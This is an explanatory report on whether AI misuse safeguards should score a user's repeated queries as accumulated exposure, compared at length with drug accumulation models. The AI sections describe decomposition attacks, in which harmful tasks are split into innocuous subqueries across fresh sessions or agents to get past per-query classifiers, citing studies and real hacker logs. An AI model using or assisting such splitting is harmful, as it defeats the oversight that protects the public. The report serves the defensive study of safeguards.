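# Should misuse through repeated AI queries be scored as accumulated exposure?

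## How misuse spread over many queries escapes per-query scoring

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on biology, chemistry and computer security well enough to help professionals, and some of the same answers could help someone do harm. The companies that run these models therefore screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. One common method, per-query scoring, judges each request and answer without regard to earlier ones. This method is weak against distributed misuse, in which someone pursues a harmful aim through many queries that each look harmless, possibly from several accounts.

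A tablet that is safe to take once can poison a patient who takes it every few hours, because each dose arrives before the body has cleared the last. Pharmacologists therefore judge a repeated drug by exposure, meaning what has built up over time from all doses, which cannot be determined from a single tablet. Whether safeguards should score a person's queries in the same way depends on how closely repeated querying resembles repeated dosing, which depends on how people access AI models.

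### Queries, sessions and accounts

A query is one request to a model together with the answer that comes back. Programs send queries through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one piece of software use another. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless: the developer's program has to send the whole conversation again with every new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes requests to its own models in the same terms. What feels to the user like a continuing conversation is a transcript that grows longer and travels back to the model each time. (Anthropic is also testing threads that keep the conversation on its side, and it deletes them within an hour of their last use.)

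A session is one conversation or one run of an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as web search. Some products have a memory feature that carries notes between sessions, but otherwise each session starts without the content of earlier ones.

According to Anthropic's *API overview*, every API request requires an account and a key that ties the request to it. But an account does not reliably identify one person, because one person can open several, and a firm that builds an app on a model may send all its customers' questions from a single account. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that such firms attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, so that it can trace misuse to one customer and avoid cutting off the rest.

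### How a safeguard scores an exchange

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add a classifier, a separate program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. If the score passes a set threshold, the system blocks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes its answer, a first stage that uses very little compute calculates a running score from the model's internal activations, smoothed so that one odd word does not trigger it. If this score passes a threshold, a second, larger classifier checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the first at 0.55 and the second at 0.45, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

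This system is a strong safeguard by the standards of the field. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on a month of real traffic. The first stage passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found one serious vulnerability, but no trick that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions they were given.

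The classifier also reads more than the latest message. An earlier version scored the request and the answer separately, and attackers beat it by scattering fragments of a forbidden question through a long harmless document and having the model put them together. When the team switched to a classifier that reads the answer alongside the preceding conversation, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. A good classifier can therefore often catch fragments within one conversation. But it can read that conversation only because the user's software resends it. A new session starts with a blank transcript, so the classifier can't see the earlier queries.

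### Five pieces in five sessions

Suppose a harmful project needs five pieces of information, A to E. Each is the sort of thing that students and tradespeople ask about every day. A safeguard gives each exchange a score *s* between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A request for all five pieces together would score 0.9, and a request for any one of them scores 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) A person opens five sessions and asks for one piece in each. The safeguard computes five separate scores, and the highest of them is what decides whether it ever acts:

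max(*s*(A), *s*(B), *s*(C), *s*(D), *s*(E)) = 0.05, while *s*(A, B, C, D, E) = 0.9.

Per-query scoring never computes the second quantity, because the five pieces come together only in the person's notes. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes this asymmetry: "The agent is stateless between conversations, but the attacker is not." None of the five judgements was a mistake. Piece A is harmless in the hands of nearly everyone who asks for it, and a threshold low enough to stop this person would stop all of them too.

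*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a mild real case from a threat report. Fraudsters who wanted remote jobs under false identities had a model draft cover letters and prepare answers to interview questions, which any honest applicant might also ask for.

Isak and Dressman tested how much the fresh sessions matter. An expert split two harmful tasks into subtasks, one of the tasks being to build a phishing kit (a set of tools for stealing passwords). They then gave the subtasks to nine models all in one message, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new session. A run succeeded if the collected outputs met half of the items on a checklist for the finished product. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for the single message, 26% for the single conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions, and refusals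 made up a shrinking share of the failures. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not meaningfully easier to misuse this way. The test also gave the attacker an advantage, because someone who already understood the task had written the list of subtasks.

Brown and colleagues removed that advantage. Their simulated attacker runs a small model without safeguards on its own computer. The small model splits the task, sends the parts to a strong, well-guarded model, and assembles the answers. The tasks were fifty multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because guarded models refused them and small models got them wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% of these questions when asked directly, but it answered 48% of the sub-questions, and with that help the attacker picked the right option 45% of the time. The right baseline for that 45% is the small model working alone, which did about as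 well as random guessing. GPT-5's direct score is lower than that only because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On harmless questions, which the strong model would answer anyway, splitting lowered accuracy. The attacker's gain therefore comes from getting past refusals, and there is no sign that splitting improves reasoning.

The sub-questions were also hard to detect one at a time. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 when distinguishing individual sub-questions from those of tasks that models answer freely. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that also read a user's earlier queries did better.

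### Splitting in hackers' own logs

Both of those studies simulate the attacker. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files left behind by real hackers' AI coding tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, and that some of them opened a new session midway through a task to get around restrictions.

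Talos lists "splitting risky actions across multiple sessions and files" among the methods that worked. Its clearest case is a toolkit called Hephaestus, which ran break-ins from start to finish without human intervention. The operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, following 15 numbered playbooks, and worded the instructions in neutral verbs. No agent had the whole objective, so none of their tasks resembled an attack. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected, and the operators broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

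This evidence shows that people do split harmful tasks across sessions, but it shows little about how often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* emphasizes the method, but Talos treats it as one of several and gives no count. Mostly the hackers said they had permission, and the model complied. The logs also come from people who carelessly left them exposed and who may not be typical. The cases concern software and break-ins, so the evidence for hazardous scientific knowledge still comes from simulations.

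Another Talos case involves accumulation within a single conversation. A hacker asked for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The real purpose became obvious as the conversation went on, and the model began to object repeatedly, but it had already delivered the basic tool. Judging the latest request correctly could not undo the help given in earlier answers.

The same month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safeguards for customers whose data it does not keep judge each interaction individually. For GPT-5, OpenAI does keep one kind of running total. It sorts requests into risk levels and warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high ones. If these requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it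 cuts off the organisation's access. But this total counts only high-risk requests, so a person who collects A to E in requests scored at 0.05 each never adds to it.

### The case for scoring each query alone

Any system that keeps a history of queries has to give up some of the advantages of per-query scoring, such as low computational overhead. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe adds only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers did, and it has no history to store or search.

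Many customers care more about privacy. OpenAI promises eligible businesses zero data retention, which means it keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. A safeguard that looks at one query can work under that promise, but one that compares today's query with last week's needs last week's query, or some trace of it, stored somewhere. Anthropic instead required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Companies objected, Microsoft restricted its internal use, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal less than three months after the launch. The matter does not seem settled, because Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2, designated in November 2026, among the models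 that need safeguards working over "a retained window of usage data", on the ground that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. OpenAI's system uses software to look for patterns in data that stays on the customer's machines, or under the customer's encryption keys, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert. If that works as described, the loss of privacy is smaller than it first appears.

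A block on a single exchange is also easier to explain than one based on months of history. Anthropic's API returns the policy category that triggered a refusal, and the user can look at the text that set it off. Using history can also introduce a different kind of error. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that retrieves a user's past queries, and warns that it may block harmless people when it retrieves unrelated queries that together resemble a plan.

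Per-query scoring is sometimes enough. If piece D is dangerous on its face, a safeguard that refuses D stops the project, whatever happens with the other four pieces, provided that the project needs D, the person cannot get D elsewhere, and the classifier recognises D in any wording. The results from Brown and colleagues lend this some support, since the attacks succeeded more often against models that answered more of the sub-questions, which suggests that refusing pieces does hinder the attacker. But when the attacker cut a task into more parts, the parts looked more ordinary and the attack worked better. An attacker may be able to split D itself into D1 and D2. The argument holds for a project with some piece that stays recognisable however finely anyone cuts it, and such a piece probably exists in some fields but not in others.

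### The comparison with a drug

When no single query carries the danger, it lies in the queries taken together, and a drug that builds up in the body seems a useful model. Isak and Dressman instead take their precedent from computer security, where intruders send small amounts of malicious data over long periods to stay below the alarm threshold. This report assembles the drug comparison from separate literatures on pharmacology and AI security, and pairs their terms as follows.

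| A drug taken repeatedly | A model queried repeatedly |
|---|---|
| Dose: the amount given at one time | Answer: what one reply adds towards a harmful capability |
| Body, in which the drug builds up | User, who keeps the answers |
| Clearance: the removal of the drug, measured as the volume of blood plasma freed of it per unit of time | Unknown |
| Toxic level | Working capability: enough pieces to carry out the harmful aim |

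The match between body and user is already slightly imperfect. A body takes in every dose, whichever pharmacy sold it, whereas a provider can observe only the accounts on its own service and has to guess which of them belong to the same person. The empty cell, where clearance has no counterpart, is a more serious problem. A drug stops building up because the body removes more of it as the level rises, and doses far enough apart barely add together. A person who has saved piece A to a file still has it a year later. If nothing corresponds to clearance, waiting between queries doesn't make anyone safer, and there is no obvious point at which a monitor can discard its record of old queries.

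## How repeated doses build up to a steady state

When a drug is taken repeatedly, its level in the body eventually stops rising. The body's clearance of the drug determines both how high the level gets and how long it takes to get there. Pharmacologists calculate both with the one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single container of fluid in which a drug mixes instantly and evenly. Real bodies are more complicated, but the model works reasonably well for many drugs, and its assumptions are few enough to check one at a time.

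### One dose

An injection of dose *D* into a container of volume *V* produces a starting concentration *C*₀ = *D*/*V*. The body then removes the drug at a rate proportional to the amount still there. If *k* is the elimination rate, the concentration *C* at time *t* follows

d*C*/d*t* = −*kC*, which gives *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(−*kt*).

The half-life, the time in which the amount present falls by half, is 0.693/*k*. Clearance is *k* × *V*.

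*Principles of Pharmacokinetics*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, uses an invented drug with a volume of distribution of 42 litres and a clearance of 60.6 millilitres a minute, which give it a half-life of 8 hours. One 100 mg injection raises the concentration to 2.38 mg per litre, less than half the 5.0 mg per litre at which side effects begin.

### Adding what is left of earlier doses

Now suppose the patient receives the same injection every *τ* hours. When the second dose arrives, a fraction *f* = e^(−*kτ*) of the first is still in the body, so the concentration jumps to *C*₀ + *C*₀*f*. Just after the third dose it is *C*₀ + *C*₀*f* + *C*₀*f*², because the first dose has now shrunk twice. Just after dose number *n* it is

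*C*ₙ = *C*₀(1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*ⁿ⁻¹).

This is a geometric series, in which each term is *f* times the one before. The University of Sheffield's *Repeated intravenous bolus doses* sums it with a standard trick: multiply the series by *f*, subtract the result from the original, and nearly every term cancels. What remains is

*C*ₙ = *C*₀(1 − *f*ⁿ)/(1 − *f*).

Since *f* is less than 1, *f*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the doses continue, and the peak approaches *C*₀/(1 − *f*). The drug has then reached a steady state, in which each dosing interval removes as much as it adds. The steady-state peak is larger than the first peak by the accumulation ratio:

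*R* = 1/(1 − *f*) = 1/(1 − e^(−*kτ*)).

(Some textbooks, including Sheffield's, use the letter *R* for the leftover fraction *f* instead.)

For the invented drug, half of each dose remains after 8 hours, so *R* is 2 when injections are 8 hours apart. The first four peaks are 2.38, 3.57, 4.17 and 4.46, and later peaks level off at 4.76, just under the 5.0 at which side effects begin. If the injections are 6 hours apart instead, the peaks rise toward 5.87, and the fourth injection takes the patient past 5.0 even though it is the same as the first.

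At steady state, with injections 8 hours apart, the patient has 200 mg in the body just after each injection. The body eliminates half of that, 100 mg, before the next injection replaces it.

For a drug taken once a day, the half-life makes an enormous difference:

| Half-life | Left after 24 hours | Accumulation ratio *R* | Four half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.6% | 1.02 | 16 hours |
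| 24 hours | 50% | 2 | 4 days |
| 7 days | 90.6% | 10.6 | 28 days |

A patient who takes the first drug daily for a year never has appreciably more of it in the body than on the first day. With the third drug, a daily dose that looks trivial eventually produces a level more than ten times as high as the first peak. *R* does not depend on the size of the dose, because doubling every dose doubles every level and leaves the ratio unchanged.

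The diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide is a real case close to the bottom row. Niazi (2026), in *Oral delivery of peptides and proteins*, gives its half-life as about 168 hours and its accumulation ratio with daily tablets as roughly 10 to 15. Less than about 1% of the semaglutide in each tablet reaches the bloodstream. Most drugs of its type fail if swallowed, but Niazi argues that this one works in large part because the body clears it slowly enough for these small amounts to build up.

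If the body removed nothing, *k* would be zero, *f* would be 1, and the formula for *R* would divide by zero. The series would become 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., so the level after *n* doses would be *n* times the level after the first, and it would never plateau. A person who saves a model's answers may accumulate information in this way.

### Why it takes four to five half-lives

After *n* doses the peak has reached a fraction 1 − *f*ⁿ of its final height, which equals 1 − e^(−*knτ*). The product *nτ* is the time covered by the *n* dosing intervals, so progress towards the plateau depends on how many half-lives that time contains. The peak reaches 50% of its final height after one half-life, 75% after two, 87.5% after three, 93.8% after four and 96.9% after five. It never fully reaches the plateau, but pharmacologists treat it as having done so after four or five half-lives because the remaining gap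 is smaller than the ordinary variation between patients.

A larger dose does not shorten the wait. It raises the plateau and every step on the way up by the same proportion. The same curve, turned upside down, describes what happens when the patient stops: about 6% of the drug remains after four half-lives. (A misuse score that decays at a fixed rate would follow this curve too.)

For drugs with long half-lives, the wait for a steady state can be a medical problem. Birkett, in *Pharmacokinetics made easy 11*, gives the example of phenobarbitone, an epilepsy drug with a half-life of about four days, which takes 12 to 20 days of daily tablets to level off. Doctors can sometimes bring a drug to its steady-state level at once with a large first dose, called a loading dose. For phenobarbitone that dose would be about 1.5 grams, which Birkett notes would kill a person who had not built up a tolerance.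 Patients can tolerate the same amount if it accumulates over weeks. The one-compartment model treats a patient who received the loading dose and one who built up to the same level as identical, because it includes the amount of drug in the body but not how the body adapts to it.

### Total and average exposure

The peak is only one way to measure exposure. The usual measure of the total is the area under the curve (AUC), the area beneath a graph of concentration against time. A brief high level and a long low one can have the same AUC. For a single dose followed until the drug has gone,

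AUC = *F* × *D*/clearance,

where *F* is the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream. For an injection into a vein, *F* is 1.

In a linear system, meaning one where doses simply add and doubling the dose doubles the level, the AUC over one steady-state interval equals the whole AUC of a single dose. Take the invented drug again, with injections every 8 hours. A single injection contributes half of its total area in its first 8 hours, a quarter in the next 8, an eighth in the 8 after that, and so on. During any one interval at steady state, the newest injection is contributing its first half, the one before it its quarter, the one before that its eighth. Together these slices make up one complete single-dose curve. The integral gives the same answer:

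∫₀^τ [*C*₀/(1 − *f*)] e^(−*kt*) d*t* = [*C*₀/(1 − *f*)] × (1 − *f*)/*k* = *C*₀/*k*,

which is the AUC of one dose from start to finish. The slicing argument does not need the decline to be exponential. As Yousef, Yáñez and colleagues (2024), in *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics*, point out, it needs only linearity, and *Time Scale Calculus*, a paper on the mathematics of repeated dosing, contains a formal proof.

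The first interval contains only the fraction 1 − *f* of that area. Dividing the steady-state interval's area by the first interval's area therefore gives 1/(1 − *f*), which is *R* again. Clinical trials usually measure accumulation as this ratio of areas.

Dividing the steady-state AUC by the length of the interval gives the average concentration:

average steady-state concentration = absorbed dose/(clearance × *τ*), with absorbed dose = *F* × *D*.

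Birkett's example is theophylline, an asthma drug, with a clearance of 2.6 litres an hour. Injections of 300 mg every 8 hours produce an average of 300/(2.6 × 8) = 14.4 mg per litre, the same as a continuous drip of 37.5 mg an hour. The average depends only on the clearance and the rate at which the drug enters the body. But the drip holds the level steady at 14.4, while the injections swing it between about 10 and 20, the range in which theophylline is useful and reasonably safe. A single daily injection of 900 mg would have the same average, with a peak of about 34 and a low point of about 4. Whether the peak, the average or the total best predicts harm depends on the drug.

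### The formula against a trial

*Evaluation of NTP42, a novel thromboxane receptor antagonist* (Reid, Maginn and colleagues, 2023) reported the first human trial of a candidate drug for heart and lung disease. Six healthy men took 15 mg once a day for a week. The drug's half-life averaged 26.1 hours after the first dose and 23.1 hours after the last. The formula predicts an accumulation ratio of 2.12 from the first half-life and 1.95 from the second. The measured ratio of AUCs was 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.41 to 2.08, which includes 1.95 and narrowly excludes 2.12.

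The agreement is decent for such a simple model, though both predictions are too high. The trial's length does not explain the gap, since a week is about seven half-lives. A more likely explanation is that many drugs leave the blood in two phases, a fast one as they spread into other tissues and a slow one as the body eliminates them. The reported half-life describes the slow phase, so a formula that applies it to the whole curve will predict too much accumulation. A half-life of about 20 hours would have given 1.75. The first-day half-life is also uncertain, because the researchers estimated it from only 18 hours of samples.

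The higher doses fit the model less well. Men who took 45 mg a day had a measured ratio of 1.38, and those who took 135 mg had 1.15, although their half-lives on the last day predict about 1.75 and 1.86. In the model, *R* cannot depend on the dose, so some part of the process was not linear. By day 7, a ninefold increase in dose had produced only about a fourfold increase in AUC. The half-lives did not shorten over the week, so faster elimination is an unlikely cause. Poorer absorption is more plausible, but the trial tested neither. With six men per group, the interval for the ratio at the top dose runs from 0.63 to 1.67, so the trend is uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, the drug "does not accumulate on repeat dosing", which is consistent with the result at the highest dose but hard to reconcile with the result at the lowest.

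### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that doses add, so the level at any moment is the sum of the levels each dose would have produced alone. Pharmacologists call this superposition. It doesn't require evenly spaced doses. If *c*(*t*) is the curve for one dose and the patient takes identical doses at irregular times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the level is *c*(*t* − *t*₁) + *c*(*t* − *t*₂) + …, counting only the doses already taken. Only the steady plateau and the formula for *R* require equal doses at equal intervals.

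Superposition requires that earlier doses not change how the body handles later ones, and Yousef and colleagues collect cases where they do. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, stimulates the enzymes that break it down. After two weeks of repeated 200 mg doses, patients had only 53.9% of the concentration that simple addition predicted. Verapamil, a heart drug, builds up more than addition predicts. The liver normally breaks down much of each dose before it reaches the general circulation, but repeated doses overwhelm this process. In one study the AUC was 788 ng·h/mL after the first dose and 1,999 at steady state. For a linear drug, the steady-state AUC would have been no higher than the full single-dose AUC. Comparing these two AUCs is therefore a practical way to test whether addition works for a given drug.

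The model also assumes that the body removes a drug at a rate proportional to the amount present, which is the same as assuming constant clearance. If the amount in the body doubles, the amount removed per hour doubles too. If removal doesn't keep pace with the amount, the drug may level off much higher or not at all.

Finally, the model assumes that one body receives every dose. If two people share a bottle of tablets, each has their own drug level, and nobody can calculate either level from the pharmacy's record of the sale. Pharmacologists rarely need to state this assumption, because researchers running a clinical trial know who took which doses. Someone who keeps a running total of AI queries can't assume that all the answers reach one person. They would also need reasons to think that the answers add up and that their effect fades at some known rate. The model's success with drugs is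 not evidence for either claim about AI answers.

### When removal has a maximum speed

Phenytoin, another epilepsy drug, shows what happens when removal stops keeping pace. Liver enzymes break it down, and there are only so many of them. At low levels most of the enzymes are idle, and doubling the amount of drug doubles the rate of removal. At high levels nearly all are busy, and extra drug has to wait. The Michaelis–Menten equation describes both conditions:

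rate of removal = *V*max × *C*/(*K*m + *C*),

where *V*max is the maximum rate and *K*m is the concentration at which removal runs at half that rate. Steady state requires removal to equal intake. Setting the two equal and solving for the concentration gives

steady-state concentration = *K*m × daily dose/(*V*max − daily dose).

The daily dose appears in the denominator, so the concentration shoots up as the dose approaches *V*max. In *What is meant by non-linear pharmacokinetics?*, Birkett works through a typical patient with a *K*m of 5 mg per litre and a *V*max of 450 mg a day:

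| Daily dose | Steady-state concentration |
|---|---|
| 300 mg | 10 mg per litre |
| 360 mg | 20 mg per litre |
| 400 mg | 40 mg per litre |
| 450 mg or more | None: the level keeps rising |

The therapeutic range is 10 to 20 mg per litre. Raising the dose by a third, from 300 to 400 mg, quadruples the concentration from 10 to 40 mg per litre, twice the top of that range. The US Food and Drug Administration's label for a brand of phenytoin includes a warning that raising the dose by 10% or more can cause poisoning. According to the same label, involuntary eye movements usually appear at about 20 mg per litre and loss of coordination at about 30.

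Phenytoin's apparent half-life also grows, from about 12 hours at low concentrations to a week or more at high ones, so the rule of four to five half-lives no longer gives a fixed waiting time. Near the top of the therapeutic range, a patient may need one to three weeks to reach steady state. A doctor who measures the level after a few days may mistake a rising level for a steady one and increase the dose. If the patient stops taking the drug after reaching a toxic level, the level may hardly change for days.

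The University of Lausanne's *Phenytoin* explains that there is no steady state when intake exceeds the maximum rate at which the body can remove the drug. A patient who absorbs 460 mg a day and can remove at most 450 mg retains at least 10 mg more every day, so the total grows for as long as the tablets continue. Removal therefore guarantees a plateau only if it can catch up with intake.

The danger point also varies from person to person. Grasela, Sheiner and colleagues, in *Steady-State Pharmacokinetics of Phenytoin from Routinely Collected Patient Data*, analysed 780 measurements from 322 patients in Japan, England and Germany. They estimated a *V*max of 415 mg a day for a 70 kg European man, with unexplained variation between individuals of 10 to 20%. A man whose *V*max is 15% lower can remove at most about 353 mg a day, so his drug level would keep rising on the 360 mg a day that keeps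 Birkett's patient steady at 20 mg per litre.

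## Which measure of drug exposure predicts toxicity

Three theophylline injections a day can give a patient the same total exposure as one large injection, but with a much lower peak concentration. Which schedule is more dangerous depends on how the drug causes harm, so pharmacologists measure exposure differently for different drugs. They use the peak for some, and the daily AUC (the area under the concentration-time curve over a day) or the total lifetime dose for others. Toxicologists who study pesticides and other poisons often measure exposure as concentration multiplied by time.

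### Comparing animals with patients

Before a company tests a new drug on many people, it gives higher doses to animals and looks for damage. It then has to estimate a safe dose for patients from the dose that was safe in, say, rats. Comparing milligrams per kilogram of body weight is imprecise, because a rat may absorb less of the drug than a person or clear it faster. So companies take blood samples during the animal studies and compare the animals' exposure with that of people.

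Guideline S3A sets out how to measure exposure in animal toxicity studies. It comes from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agree on common standards, and the FDA published the American edition as *Toxicokinetics* (1995). Researchers usually measure AUC and peak concentration, but they may choose other measures case by case. In the first repeated-dose study, they may measure exposure at the start and again towards the end to see whether the drug is building up or the animals have begun to remove it faster. Ideally, even the lowest dose gives the animals slightly more exposure than any patient will have. The FDA also cautions that a drug can reach high concentrations in one organ while its level in the blood stays low.

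The safety margin is the animals' exposure divided by the patients' exposure. The ICH's 2012 answers to questions about safety studies generally call for AUC in this calculation, and for many drugs a top animal dose that produces 50 times the expected human AUC is high enough. But they allow peak concentration in special cases, such as drugs that might cause seizures. A seizure can start within minutes of a high peak, even if the drug level is low for the rest of the day.

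The safety margin can differ greatly depending on whether exposure is measured by AUC or by peak level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rats receive a drug steadily in their food, which keeps their blood level at 50 mg/L all day and gives an AUC of 1,200 mg·h/L. Patients take one tablet, which gives a brief peak of 10 mg/L and an AUC of 24 mg·h/L. The margin is 50 by AUC but only 5 by peak. If the drug damages the liver slowly, the larger margin may be the right one, but if it causes seizures, the rat study is much less reassuring than the AUC margin suggests.

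### Vancomycin and the daily AUC

Vancomycin treats serious infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many other antibiotics. Too little fails to control the infection, and too much can injure the kidneys. In their dosing guideline for four American professional societies, Rybak, Le and colleagues (2020) recommend a daily AUC between 400 and 600 mg·h/L, assuming the bacteria have the usual sensitivity to vancomycin.

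AUC measures a total, but a daily AUC effectively measures a level, because it equals the day's average concentration multiplied by 24 hours. The recommended range therefore corresponds to an average of about 17 to 25 mg per litre. A patient with a daily AUC of 500 has accumulated 7,000 after two weeks, but the doctor still compares 500 with the range, so exposure from earlier days does not count.

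The previous guideline, from 2009, recommended a trough of 15 to 20 mg per litre. The trough is the concentration just before the next dose, and measuring it takes only one blood sample. But patients with the same trough can have quite different AUCs. Suppose two patients receive injections every 12 hours and both have troughs of 15. In the first, the drug's half-life is 12 hours, so the level falls by half between injections and each peak is 30. In the second, the half-life is 6 hours, so the level falls by half twice and each peak is 60. According to the one-compartment model, the first patient's daily AUC is about 519, well within the range, and the second's is about 779.

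Rybak and colleagues collected several studies that link a high AUC to kidney injury. In one, 30.8% of patients with an AUC above 1,300 developed it, compared with 13.1% of the others. In another, of 323 patients, those with a first-day AUC of at least 677 had three to four times the risk. In a third, of 1,280 patients, the odds of kidney injury fell by about half when doctors chose doses to reach a target AUC instead of a target trough. The median AUC also fell, from 705 to 474, so the patients may have benefited simply because they received less of the drug.

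Most of this evidence is retrospective. The kidneys remove vancomycin from the blood, so kidney injury also raises the AUC, which may explain some of the association. An AUC of 600 is not a sharp boundary either. *Relationship between nephrotoxicity and area under the concentration–time curve of vancomycin*, a study of intensive-care patients, found a risk between 500 and 600 as well. In a small study from September 2026, *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations*, 7 of 23 patients above 600 developed kidney injury, compared with 5 of 29 at or below it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trough was no better a predictor in that study, where 22.7% of the patients with the lowest troughs had kidney injury.

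### Doxorubicin and the lifetime dose

Doxorubicin, an anthracycline cancer drug, can damage the heart in two ways, and each needs its own measure of exposure. *Assessment and Management of Cardiotoxicity in Hematologic Malignancies* describes an early form, with irregular heartbeats or sudden weakness of the heart, which is more common after large single doses and goes away when treatment stops. The later form is a lasting weakness of the heart muscle, and its risk depends on the total dose the patient has ever received.

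Doctors measure the dose in milligrams per square metre of body surface. *Role of mitochondria in doxorubicin-mediated cardiotoxicity* cites a retrospective study in which heart failure affected 5% of patients at a cumulative dose of 400 mg/m², 16% at 500, 26% at 550 and 48% at 700. The cumulative dose predicts the risk, but the risk rises much faster than the dose. Going from 400 to 550 mg/m² increases the dose by 38% and multiplies the risk by about five. *Inter-Individual Variation and Cardioprotection in Anthracycline-Induced Heart Failure* reports that the first study to demonstrate the effect, in 1979, also found that the risk rose little up to about 500 mg/m² and steeply above that.

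Blood levels of doxorubicin do not show the damage that builds up over repeated doses. Suppose a patient receives 60 mg/m² every three weeks. The drug's half-life is at most two days, so less than a thousandth of one dose remains when the next is given, and the accumulation ratio is practically 1. The ninth treatment therefore produces the same peak and AUC as the first. But by then the patient has received 540 mg/m² in total, and the risk of heart failure has risen from very small to roughly one in four, because the damage from each dose remains after the body clears the drug.

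*Cardiovascular Toxicities from Systemic Breast Cancer Therapy* describes the late form of heart damage as progressive and irreversible, and says it can appear ten years or more after treatment. Doctors therefore can't wait for symptoms before they start adding up doses. In its prescribing information, Pfizer tells doctors to include earlier doses of related drugs, which also damage the heart, so the total doesn't reset when a patient changes hospitals or drugs. Pfizer's risk figures show that the total matters a great deal on a given schedule, but they apply specifically to doses three weeks apart, so they don't show that the schedule is irrelevant.

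### Concentration multiplied by time

Haber's rule is a simple way to combine how much of a poison is present with how long it is there. If *C* is the concentration and *t* the time until a given effect, such as the death of half the test animals, then

*C* × *t* = constant.

Under Haber's rule, the same effect takes twice as long at half the concentration. When the concentration is steady, *C* × *t* is the AUC, so the rule means that total AUC alone determines the effect.

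For many poisons this is wrong, and toxicologists add an exponent:

*Cⁿ* × *t* = constant.

If *n* is greater than 1, high concentrations do more than their share of the harm. If *n* is less than 1, duration matters more. Compare a steady 10 mg per litre for 24 hours with 40 mg per litre for 6 hours, which has the same AUC:

| Exponent *n* | Time needed at half the concentration | Harm from the short exposure, relative to the long one |
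|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as long | 4 times as much |
| 1 (Haber's rule) | Twice as long | The same |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | Half as much |

Some authors put the exponent on time instead and write *C* × *tᵇ* = constant, in which case *n* is 1/*b*. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, a review of a class of insecticides, uses this version and relates the exponent to how the poison binds to the receptors it acts on, which are molecules on or in cells. If the poison binds irreversibly, the effect follows Haber's rule or grows even faster with time. Experiments with some cancer-causing substances gave a *b* of about 2. This could happen if each receptor keeps causing damage after the poison binds to it, because the number of affected receptors grows steadily and the damage then grows with the square of time. If the poison binds reversibly but comes off slowly, *b* is less than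 1, and a long exposure at a low concentration does less harm than Haber's rule predicts.

Researchers usually estimate the exponent by plotting the logarithm of the lethal dose against the logarithm of time, where Haber's rule predicts a slope of −1. *Long-term field-realistic exposure to a next-generation pesticide, flupyradifurone, impairs honey bee behaviour* reported a slope of −1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.49 to −0.70. This is consistent with Haber's rule, but the interval is wide enough that halving the daily dose could make the bees take anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7 times as long to die. Short tests can also miss the effect of time. *Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide* found cumulative toxicity in honeybees that the standard ten-day test had not revealed.

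Another extension adds a threshold concentration *C*₀, as in *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves*:

(*C* − *C*₀)*ⁿ* × *t* = constant.

As *C* falls towards *C*₀, the time needed to produce the effect grows without limit, and below *C*₀ no exposure is long enough. Under plain Haber's rule, any concentration produces the effect if the animal lives long enough. The difference between the two rules is hard to detect in short experiments but becomes very large over years of low exposure.

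### Staggered paracetamol overdoses

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is safe at recommended doses, but an overdose can destroy the liver. Some people take too much at once, while others take a staggered overdose, repeatedly exceeding the recommended amount over hours or days, often because they are in pain.

Craig, Bates and colleagues (2012), in *Staggered overdose pattern and delay to hospital presentation*, studied 663 patients admitted to an Edinburgh hospital with severe liver injury from paracetamol between 1992 and 2008. The 161 who had taken staggered overdoses died more often than those who had taken a single overdose (37.3% compared with 27.8%). Yet they had taken about a tenth less paracetamol in total, and their blood levels on admission were half as high (37.8 mg per litre compared with 75.6), according to *Slow paracetamol poisoning possible* (McNamara, 2011).

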